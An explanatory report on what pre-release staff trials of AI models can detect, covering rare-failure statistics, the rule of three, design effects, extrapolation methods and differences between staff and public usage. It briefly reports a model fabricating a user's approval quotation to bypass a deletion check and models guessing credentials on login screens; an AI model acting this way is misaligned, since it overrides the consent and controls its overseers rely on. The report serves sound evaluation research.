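# How much testing by a company's own staff finds in AI systems before release

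## What a staff trial is and what counts as finding a failure

A staff trial is a period in which a company's employees use an AI model that the company has not yet released, mostly for their ordinary work. The models in this report are large language models, which answer written messages and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer, such as repairing software. Employees use the new model to write code, draft documents and answer questions, and the developers learn of some of the problems while they can still change the model. Trials run for days or weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and published its assessment of the model in April.

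Software companies have long run staff trials of their own products, a practice they call dogfooding. The term goes back to a 1988 email at Microsoft. Paul Maritz was running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers, and told his team they would have to become the users and eat their own dog food. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, Maritz got the image from a colleague, Jim Harris, who liked to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, then gave the name to an internal server, and the term caught on.

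At Microsoft, "dogfooding" came to have a fairly strict meaning, which was running a prerelease product where real work depends on it. Raymond Chen (2011), in *Microspeak*, gave the example of a prerelease mail server that uncovers a bug in a prerelease version of Windows. The whole Windows division cannot send email while engineers investigate, so nobody overlooks the defect. A language model that flatters its users or cites a nonexistent book causes no such disruption, which is one reason to doubt that dogfooding's good reputation carries over to models unchanged.

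Companies have also rarely measured how much staff trials find. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes traditional dogfooding as largely a qualitative stage, in which people try the product and pass on their impressions. Estimating how much a trial finds requires counting uses and failures. A *use* is one message and its answer, or one task given to an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself). A *failure* is one occasion on which the model does something its developer would want to prevent, including things the developer has not thought of yet. A *failure type* is a kind of failure that recurs, such as flattery or invented sources, and its *failure rate* is the share of uses in which it occurs. If a model invents sources in 20 of 10,000 uses, the failure rate is 0.2%.

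### Where staff use sits among the checks

A candidate model is the version of a model that a company is considering for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's developers try out many small training changes separately, combine them into a single updated model, and evaluate that model for launch.

The candidate then goes through a series of checks. Fixed evaluations score every candidate's answers to the same prepared questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and so on. Experienced employees talk with the model at length to get a feel for it; OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Safety evaluations cover dangerous requests and subjects such as suicide, and a bad result can block the launch. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds specialist red teaming, in which trained testers inside and outside the company try to make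 the model fail. The company then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the existing model. Finally, it releases the model, to everyone or in stages, and monitors how it behaves in public use.

That 2025 list includes only the expert sessions, not ordinary work by staff. By 2026 such work was a recognisable stage of testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) places limited, monitored internal use after the fixed evaluations and before any wider access. OpenAI's reason is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Anthropic now also runs some checks before the staff trial. It held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. When a model can act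 on a company's own computers, the staff trial is already a kind of release, because the company itself is exposed to any harm the model might do.

The staff may also be testing a slightly different version of the model from the one the public gets, because training continues during a trial and developers save successive versions, or snapshots. Anthropic's employees started on an early version of Mythos Preview, while most of the published evaluations used the final one. Using an early snapshot gives the developer some evidence about the released model, but less than the same amount of use of the released model would.

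Ordinary use also differs from an organised bug hunt, in which employees put their work aside and try to break the model. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) made a similar distinction for software. In *debug testing*, testers look for failures where they suspect them, while in *operational testing*, they give the program the inputs it will meet in service and see whether it fails. A bug hunt is debug testing, and its success depends on whether the testers guess the weak spots correctly. A staff trial resembles operational testing, but operational testing works as intended only if the test inputs match real use, and employees of an AI company use the model for their own work rather than the public's.

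### How a model failure differs from a software bug

The classical theory of software testing makes assumptions that fit language models poorly. In their model of a program, Frankl and colleagues explicitly assume that the same input always gives the same result and that a repair does not introduce new failures, though they add that the second assumption is not necessarily true.

A language model normally draws its answer at random from a great many possible ones, some likelier than others. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer 999 times and a bad one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt an "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. Write $p_B(x)$ for that chance, with $x$ the prompt and $B$ the behaviour, and $u(x)$ for the share of all uses in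 which people send that prompt. The failure rate is then

$$r_B = \sum_x u(x)\,p_B(x).$$

The shares $u(x)$ together describe the usage mix, which software engineers call the operational profile. So a failure rate depends on both the model and its users, and the same model can have a different rate in a different office.

The formula also leaves out whether a failure can be repeated, which matters a good deal to a tester. A failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. An employee who runs into that failure can repeat the prompt, see the failure again and show it to a colleague. But the same rate could mean that every prompt fails one time in a thousand. The repeat will then almost certainly look fine, and whoever reads the report may well close it as impossible to reproduce.

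In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no tricks to get round the models' training. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at random. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests on the single try, and to 17.9% of them at least once in the 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 1.6% and 74.0%. An automatic judge marked the answers, and small errors add up over 10,000 tries. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63% of requests appear to have produced a harmful answer. But that error rate would also have pushed Olmo's figure far above 17.9%, so unless the judge errs much more often on some models than on others, most of the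 rise for Llama is real. Small models and harmful requests are very different from an engineer's everyday use, but the results do show that one good answer to a prompt is weak evidence about the next answer to the same prompt.

Repairing a language model also differs from repairing a conventional program. In a conventional program, a programmer can often trace a failure to a *fault*, a static defect in the code such as a wrong expression, then change it and run the test again. Frankl and colleagues point out that people identify a fault only by the change that cured it, so a second team might make other changes and list other faults. A language model usually has no line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from the training as a whole, and a developer who retrains it to remove one failure type may affect others. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 update of GPT-4o became flattering because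 of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives an example of a single cause with widespread effects. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded guessing. Anthropic then built test tasks that had not shown this flaw in training, and found that all its production models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess credentials in every run. It audited the training tasks and removed around half of those involving computer use from future runs, pending improvements. That repair is aimed at later models, and a retrained model needs testing afresh because no one can assume it will be the current one minus its known failures.

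### From occurrence to recognition

*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises Ammann and Offutt's standard account of what must happen for a test to reveal a fault: the test must reach the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong state, the error must carry through to the final state, and the tester must be able to see the wrong part of that state. For a language model, the first three conditions amount to a single event, a bad answer or action, and most of the difficulty lies in what happens afterwards, including whether the tester notices the failure.

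A type of failure counts as a *find* if it occurred during testing, someone or something noticed it, it went into a report or log, and the people responsible recognised it as a problem. It doesn't have to be fixed, since a company can recognise a problem and release the model anyway.

Software now detects some of the failures in staff trials. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its internal traffic, and in one session they caught Fable 5.1 faking a user's approval. The model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, and it got past the check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user approved. An employee who sees the job finish has little reason to go back and read the approval. Anthropic reports that its monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they covered. That figure excludes any failures the monitors missed.

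Monitoring can also change the order in which a failure is noticed and recorded. If the company records every session, the failure is in the log before anybody notices it, and a search weeks later can still find it. When the company relies on complaints, an employee must first notice the failure and then decide whether it is worth writing down. Both methods have weaknesses, and in its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls internal users' reports on the model's strengths and weaknesses "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

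The losses from unnoticed and unreported failures multiply. As an invented example, suppose a staff trial comes to 100,000 uses and a type of failure occurs once in 10,000. The trial should then contain about ten such failures. If employees notice one in five and report half of what they notice, the developers can expect one report, the same number they would expect from 10,000 uses if every failure were noticed and reported.

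Recognition differs from the other points where failures are lost because it is closer to a single decision about a whole type of failure. If ten employees remark that the new model is rather agreeable, and the team reading the remarks files them under "tone", all ten are lost together. In the theory of Frankl and colleagues, a specification determines what counts as failure by listing the permitted outputs for each input. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but it is written in prose, so somebody still has to judge whether a given answer was warm or fawning.

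### Two meanings of yield

The *yield* of a testing method is the share of what is wrong that it finds. That can mean the share of failure types, or the share of the total failure rate, and the two can be very far apart. Imagine a model with 100 failure types, no two of which ever occur in the same use:

| Failure types | Rate of each | Failures per million uses | Share of types | Share of total failure rate |
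|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 common | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 91.0% |
| 9 uncommon | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 8.2% |
| 90 rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 90% | 0.8% |

A staff trial that finds only the common type of failure has a yield of 1% by types and 91% by rate. A team of bug hunters that finds all 90 rare types and nothing else has a yield of 90% by types, but repairing all 90 perfectly would reduce failures only from 10,990 to 10,900 per million uses.

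Frankl and colleagues criticized their own field for mostly judging a testing method by its chance of exposing a failure. They instead compared methods by how reliable the program would be after testers had fixed everything they found. By that measure, the method most likely to expose a failure can be the worse choice, because the failures it finds may be trivial. They constructed some cases in which searching for failures leaves the program more reliable, and others in which waiting for them to occur does. Which cases real software resembles is an empirical question.

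A failure's importance depends on its consequences as well as its rate, and Frankl and colleagues say that they did not account for consequences. One of the 90 rare types might be a model deleting a customer's files. The number of uses also matters. At a billion uses a day, a failure type with a rate of one in a million occurs about a thousand times daily, which would not be negligible if each failure deleted files.

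Each measure has a weakness. The count of types depends on how people define a type. Flattery could be one type or five (praise for bad poems, agreement with false beliefs, and so on), and splitting it changes the yield by types without changing the model. Adding up failure rates avoids that problem because splitting a type leaves the total the same. But the total depends on the usage mix. A release decision should use the public's mix, and a staff trial samples only the staff's. A trial could therefore find failures that account for nine-tenths of the rate employees face but much less of the rate the public will face. Ordinary software has the same problem. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Software Performance Engineering* (2022), dogfooding catches obvious performance problems early but is a poor guide to what the average user will experience.

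## How rare a failure a staff trial can show

Employees can only notice and report failures that happen while they are using the model, so the number of uses puts a ceiling on what a staff trial can find. Take a failure type with failure rate $p$, and suppose for now that uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one use makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each use then goes well with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ uses go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. So the chance of at least one failure is

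$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln(1-p)$ is then very close to $-p$. The chance of seeing a failure then depends only on $np$, the average number of failures to expect. If that average is one, the chance that a trial contains at least one failure is 63%.

In a hypothetical trial, 3,000 employees each send the candidate model 40 messages a day for 10 working days, for a total of 1.2 million messages.

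| Failure rate | Average number in the trial | Chance of at least one | Failures per day among 2.5 billion public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | over 99.99% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2 | 70% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 11% | 250 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.012 | 1.2% | 25 |

People sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Today's number is probably higher. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users across its products by July 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Even at the 2025 volume, the public sends 1.2 million messages in about 41 seconds.

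Making the trial somewhat bigger wouldn't help much. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, a company would need about 30 million uses, or 25 times as many as in this trial.

Seeing a failure once also leaves its rate very uncertain. One failure in 1.2 million uses is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about 1 in 47 million and 1 in 215,000. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that means between about 50 and more than 11,000 failures a day, a range wide enough that a developer might well make different decisions at each end.

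Comparing two models takes even more data. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 1% of its value, a tester who samples uses at random needs about 100 million of them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer tests. The tester learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those far more often, and then corrects for having oversampled them. In the paper's results, models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. But the method needs a task with a known standard of success, and one purpose of a staff trial is to find problems for which nobody has written a test.

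### What a trial without failures rules out

Suppose a particular failure type never occurs in the trial. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this comes from setting the chance of no failures to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np \approx 2.996 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ uses without a failure is about $3/n$. For the illustrative trial, the bound is 1 in 400,000. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day could therefore have up to 6,250 such failures daily and still be consistent with the clean trial at the 95% level.

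The rule is popular in medicine, where people are also tempted to read zero as safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but not a lower one. Drug-safety specialists can also apply the rule to subgroups such as one sex or age band, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It applies to subgroups of a model's messages too. If 12,000 of the 1.2 million messages are in Hindi and none of them goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate in Hindi is 1 in 4,000, however many English messages went well.

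*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The formula can include thoroughness as the chance $d$ that a failure reaches the developers, which makes the bound $3/(nd)$. If only one failure in ten reaches them, the bound for the illustrative trial rises from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 40,000.

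The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, chosen for caution, can backfire when used in further calculations. If a developer checks for 100 failure types and sees none of them, adding up the 100 separate bounds gives a total failure rate of up to $300/n$, or 1 in 4,000. But because the trial contained no failure of any type, the rule applies to all of them together, and the bound on the total is still $3/n$, which makes the sum a hundred times too high.

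The paper offers a Bayesian alternative. The tester writes down how likely each failure rate seemed before the trial (the prior) and updates it with the result. Priors meant to assume no knowledge can give different estimates. If all rates from 0 to 1 start out equally likely, the average estimate after a trial with no failures is about 1 in 1.2 million, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. The paper argues for using whatever information exists, and a developer usually has some, such as how often the previous model failed in the same way.

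### When the same people repeat the same tasks

The 1.2 million uses are not independent, although all of these figures were calculated as if they were. An engineer who spends two weeks on one program sends many variations of the same request, often with the same saved instructions attached. Within a long conversation, each answer also depends on the earlier messages. If the model handles that program well, most of the engineer's 400 messages confirm the same thing.

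The chance of seeing a failure in the trial can be much lower than the table gives if the failure affects only a few users. Suppose that only people who convert old payroll software encounter a failure, that one user in 100,000 does this work, and that the model fails in one of every ten of their uses. The overall failure rate is 1 in a million, for which the table gives a 70% chance of at least one failure. But the failure can appear in the trial only if at least one of the 3,000 employees converts payroll software. The chance of that is about 3% if employees are no more likely than other users to do this work. The average number of failures is still 1.2, because the rare trial that includes such an employee has about 40.

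The general formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. Let each employee make $m$ uses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two uses by the same person, counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance for one employee is the sum of $m$ separate variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With independent uses the bracket would be 1. Statisticians call it the design effect, and dividing by it gives the number of independent uses that would measure the failure rate equally well:

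$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that another use by the same person fails, given that one has failed. In the payroll example, $\rho$ is 0.1. With 400 uses per employee, the design effect is 40.9, so 1.2 million uses are equivalent to about 29,000 independent ones. With 29,000 uses, the detection formula gives a 2.9% chance of at least one failure, close to the direct answer. The rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

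Extra days can therefore add much less than extra people. If the company doubles the length of the trial and everyone carries on with the same tasks, the effective number of uses rises only from about 29,300 to 29,700, whereas doubling the staff doubles it. In practice a second fortnight brings some new tasks, so the gain from a longer trial falls between these two.

$\rho$ depends on the type of failure. It is close to zero for a random failure that is equally likely on any prompt, so all 1.2 million uses count, but it is high for a failure tied to particular prompts or kinds of work. A developer that keeps logs could estimate $\rho$ for known failure types by checking how often employees who saw a failure once saw it again.

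Some evidence suggests that even the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to trick the models under test. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the small model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, and the worst of the 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. Most office requests are very different from these questions, and the worst of 25 rewordings is an extreme by design. Still, having a second employee ask the same thing in different words is probably a better test than having the first employee ask again.

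### Forecasting failures too rare to occur in testing

Counting each use only as a failure or a success, as above, loses information, because two prompts can both get good answers even though one had a 1-in-50 chance of a bad answer and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that testing hasn't yet produced.

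Their method starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the behaviour in question. Most of the danger usually lies in the few prompts with the highest values, and a larger set of prompts will tend to contain a higher maximum. The question is how fast that maximum grows. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

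and write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. They assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a<0.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve to get $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert the result back to a probability. The "Gumbel-tail method" is named after the Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events like the worst flood in a century, shows that the maxima of many different distributions come to follow the Gumbel distribution. The maxima of some other distributions come to follow one of two other forms, so the straight line remains an assumption about the model.

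In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, here three quarters, so the exponents run $-4$, $-3$, $-2.25$, $-1.69$. One prompt in 10,000 should have about a 0.6% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 100,000 about a 2% chance. The developer gets these figures from 1,000 prompts, quite possibly without seeing any bad answers.

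In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before training as assistants). For each substance, a version of Claude that does not refuse such requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the information. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling any answers. From test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

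The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures are right, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor in the thousands, on average. The average absolute error stayed below 0.02, so many of these misses were between tiny probabilities. For forecasts to 10,000 prompts, increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 1.29.

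Underestimating risk is the worse mistake for safety. The method underestimated risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also forecast a quantity closer to what a staff trial measures, the chance of at least one bad answer when each of $n$ prompts gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The calculation uses the detection formula with a separate probability for each prompt. Forecasts that used 1,000 prompts to predict results for as many as 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up.

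Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many instructions like those a business might give it. The average error in the forecast maximum was 0.05, or 0.14 for questions on which no test instruction had made the bad choice the more likely one. In the other, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This result is encouraging, but sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation.

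Work in 2026 has reduced the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator that could supply the forecast's inputs. Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same question in both.

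*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's internals. It starts with random prompts and moves step by step towards those that produce more extreme answers, tracking how rare each step is. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model would write enormously long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour would be in public use.

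The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have two large gaps when applied to a staff trial. Someone must name a behaviour before anyone can calculate its probability, so the method can show that a known type of failure is rarer or more common than it looked, but it can't be used to find a new one. It also assumes that test prompts and public prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition by drawing both from the same pool, but a staff trial doesn't, because the mix of uses is different. The extrapolation is also longer, since going from 1.2 million staff uses to a single day of ChatGPT is a 2,000-fold jump, and the longest in the main experiment was 900-fold.

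Drawing test prompts from the right distribution may still not be enough. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

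One cause Jones and colleagues identify is that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, prompts built to break the model made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three. A line fitted to the ten highest scores from ordinary prompts describes only ordinary prompts, so a better way of fitting it would not help. The payroll failure poses the same problem for a staff trial, because if nobody converts payroll software, the logs may contain no near misses to extrapolate from. The researchers generated all the prompts for a given substance from one set of instructions, which probably made them more uniform than real traffic and easier to forecast.

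Schwarzer and Niekum also found that fitting the line to only ten points tends to make forecasts too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time. The upward bias is a poor substitute for a safety margin, because missing a kind of prompt can easily outweigh it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases fall near the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. When staff and public prompts differ, though, the retraining needs samples of public prompts.

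## How staff use differs from public use

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, developed a method for testing a product's tasks in the same proportions as in real use. An operational profile is, in practice, a list of a product's tasks with the probability of each. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) used this profile to guide testing and to divide development effort among the product's functions.

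Musa's worked example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwarded telephone calls. The testers had 500 test cases and, following the profile, assigned 17% of them, or 85, to processing fax calls. Musa also adjusts the proportions for operations where a failure would be especially serious. AT&T used the wider method on a telephone switching system, and problems reported by customers fell by a factor of ten. That drop can't all be attributed to the profile, because the method also includes reliability targets and a choice of design and code reviews. Musa also had a financial interest in the method, since he taught a paid course in it.

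In a staff trial, nobody allocates test cases across kinds of use, so any correction for the usage mix has to come afterwards. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, proposed a way to convert a reliability result from one usage profile to another, based on how much more or less often each segment of the program's code would run. A language model has no comparable segments, since the same network answers questions about cooking and tax. A developer can instead sort uses into classes by subject or task.

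### Correcting for the usage mix

Let $s_c$ be the share of staff uses that fall in class $c$, and $r_c$ the failure rate within that class. A trial of $n$ uses should then contain, on average,

$$E_c = n\,s_c\,r_c$$

failures from the class. The same formula gives the number in public use, with the public's total and the public's share in place of the staff's.

Suppose that conversations about personal relationships make up 2% of public messages but 0.05% of staff messages. The hypothetical trial of 1.2 million messages would then contain 600 of them. If the model fails in one of every 1,000 such messages, the trial would produce 0.6 failures on average, with a 45% chance of at least one. With the public's mix of topics, the same trial would contain 24,000 such messages and produce about 24 failures. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the public would send 50 million such messages a day and encounter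 50,000 failures.

Increasing ordinary staff use is an inefficient way to find the failure. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 messages about relationships, and because these make up only 0.05% of staff messages, the trial would need six million messages in total. Asking staff to send another 2,400 messages about relationships would give the same chance and enlarge the existing trial by only 0.2%. However, the company has to know which kind of message is underrepresented, and messages that people write on request may not resemble real ones.

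The developer can also correct the estimate of the overall failure rate. Write $v_c$ for the public's share of class $c$, $n_c$ for the number of staff uses in it and $k_c$ for the failures among them. The estimated public failure rate is

$$\hat r_{\text{public}} = \sum_c v_c\,\frac{k_c}{n_c}.$$

If the 600 messages about relationships contain one failure and the other 1,199,400 messages contain 120, the raw failure rate is about 1 in 9,900. Weighting the messages by the public's shares removes a bias and gives a rate of about 1 in 7,600. But it also makes the estimate depend on a handful of events, because a single failure among the relationship messages now counts as much as 41 failures elsewhere. The estimate would have been 1 in 10,200 with no failure among those messages and 1 in 6,100 with two.

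Even if none of the 600 messages fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, or 250,000 failures a day among the public's 50 million messages. If staff never use the model for a task, the trial can't bound the failure rate on that task, even with reweighting.

All of this assumes that staff and the public have the same failure rate within a class, which is doubtful for broad classes. The class "relationships" may include both an employee who asks for help with an awkward email to a sister and a stranger who writes at night after a divorce. Even the wording of a request can change a failure rate by orders of magnitude. Finer classes make the assumption safer but leave fewer uses in each. Dividing 1.2 million uses evenly among 1,000 classes leaves 1,200 per class, enough to rule out only rates above 1 in 400. Replaying past public conversations would supply the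 public's mix of uses directly, but any change to the prompts around them adds its own error.

### What the public and AI company staff use models for

The 2% in the example is close to a real figure. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. According to United Nations University, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, programming for 4.2%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. OpenAI also sorted messages by purpose and classed 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting something done and 11% as expressing, which includes personal reflection and play.

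The study covered only consumer plans. Business customers, and people who use the models through other companies' software, presumably use them more for work and less for chatting. Even the small shares amount to a lot of use, because 0.4% of 2.5 billion daily messages is 10 million.

The best published evidence on staff use is Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. Respondents reported that Claude Code made up most of their use of Claude. 55% used Claude daily to find and fix errors in code, and 42% used it daily to understand existing code. Even among non-technical employees, 51.5% of Claude Code sessions were for debugging, such as fixing network problems.

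These figures can't establish the usage mix for the whole company, because the survey covered only engineers and researchers, the keenest users were probably the most likely to answer, and the transcripts exclude ordinary chat. Still, the difference between staff and public use is unlikely to be small. If programming made up only half of staff messages, its share would be about 12 times its share on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The illustrative trial would then include 600,000 programming messages, compared with about 50,000 if staff used the system as the public does.

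Staff's heavy use of AI for programming is useful to a company that sells to programmers. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* puts programming at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. That isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%, because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages and the two companies sort conversations differently. Still, the difference suggests that Anthropic's engineers are more like Anthropic's customers than like ChatGPT's users.

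Staff and public probably use the model differently for programming too. The engineers in the interviews tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull, and to keep high-level design for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Few of them would ask for a whole application and put it online without reading the code, as someone who cannot program might. The trial would therefore include many programming uses but very little of that kind.

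Musa recommended estimating a new product's profile from an earlier release, and thought that even an inaccurate profile was far better than none. With language models, the estimate can go out of date quickly. Between February and August 2025, the share of Anthropic's Claude Code transcripts devoted to new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share for design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Better models may have caused this, or teams may have adopted the tool for different work. If better models were the cause, a candidate model will itself change the mix of tasks that the developer is trying to match.

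What people ask an AI system also varies with the time and date. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that work-related requests to Claude decline at weekends, requests for advice about sleep peak at around 5 a.m., and questions about tax surge near filing deadlines. A staff trial on ten working days in September would miss weekend use and include few questions about sleep or tax, however many employees took part.

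### What is known about internal use of ordinary software

Employees do not always use their own company's software. *Social dogfood* (Dunne and Malone, 2017) mentions a leaked memo in which Yahoo's chief executive complained that only 25% of employees were willing to use Yahoo's mail program for work. The paper contrasts this with Gmail, reporting that most Google employees tested it for several months and that two Google leaders credited its success to that testing.

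Dunne and Malone's own data come closer to measuring what internal use finds. They studied about 2,000 defects in a cloud service for messaging, web conferencing and video, recorded over 22 months from January 2015. The company had four in-house test teams, for functions, performance, security and the system as a whole. The system team found 48% of the defects caught in-house. Customers found 81% of the defects discovered after release, and developers, testers and other employees found the rest. Dunne and Malone conclude that customers are more likely to find a defect after release than internal users dogfooding the product.

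That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the study gives no number of users or hours of use for either group, and customers of a global service probably far outnumber its developers. The employees were also using the product after release, when earlier testing had already removed many of the defects that people like them would find. Dunne and Malone propose a two-week dogfooding programme before release, combining employees with a crowd of outside testers from varied backgrounds, but they did not measure one.

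The evidence on overlap is just as limited. Almost everything the customers found was a functional defect, meaning that a feature did not do what it should. Functional defects found by customers made up 77% of all defects found after release. Performance defects found by customers made up 1%, and customers found no security defects. In-house, functional defects found by the system team, the function team and the developers made up 55% of all defects. Employees and customers therefore found the same broad kind of defect, but these figures don't show whether employees would have found the particular defects that customers did. Customers also could not find defects that employees had already found and fixed before release.

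Of the defects found in the first four weeks after a release, about 31% appeared in the first week, 21% in each of the next two and 27% in the fourth. A two-week trial that exactly reproduced the first two weeks of public use would have found about half of these defects. A trial with fewer, less varied users would presumably have found less.

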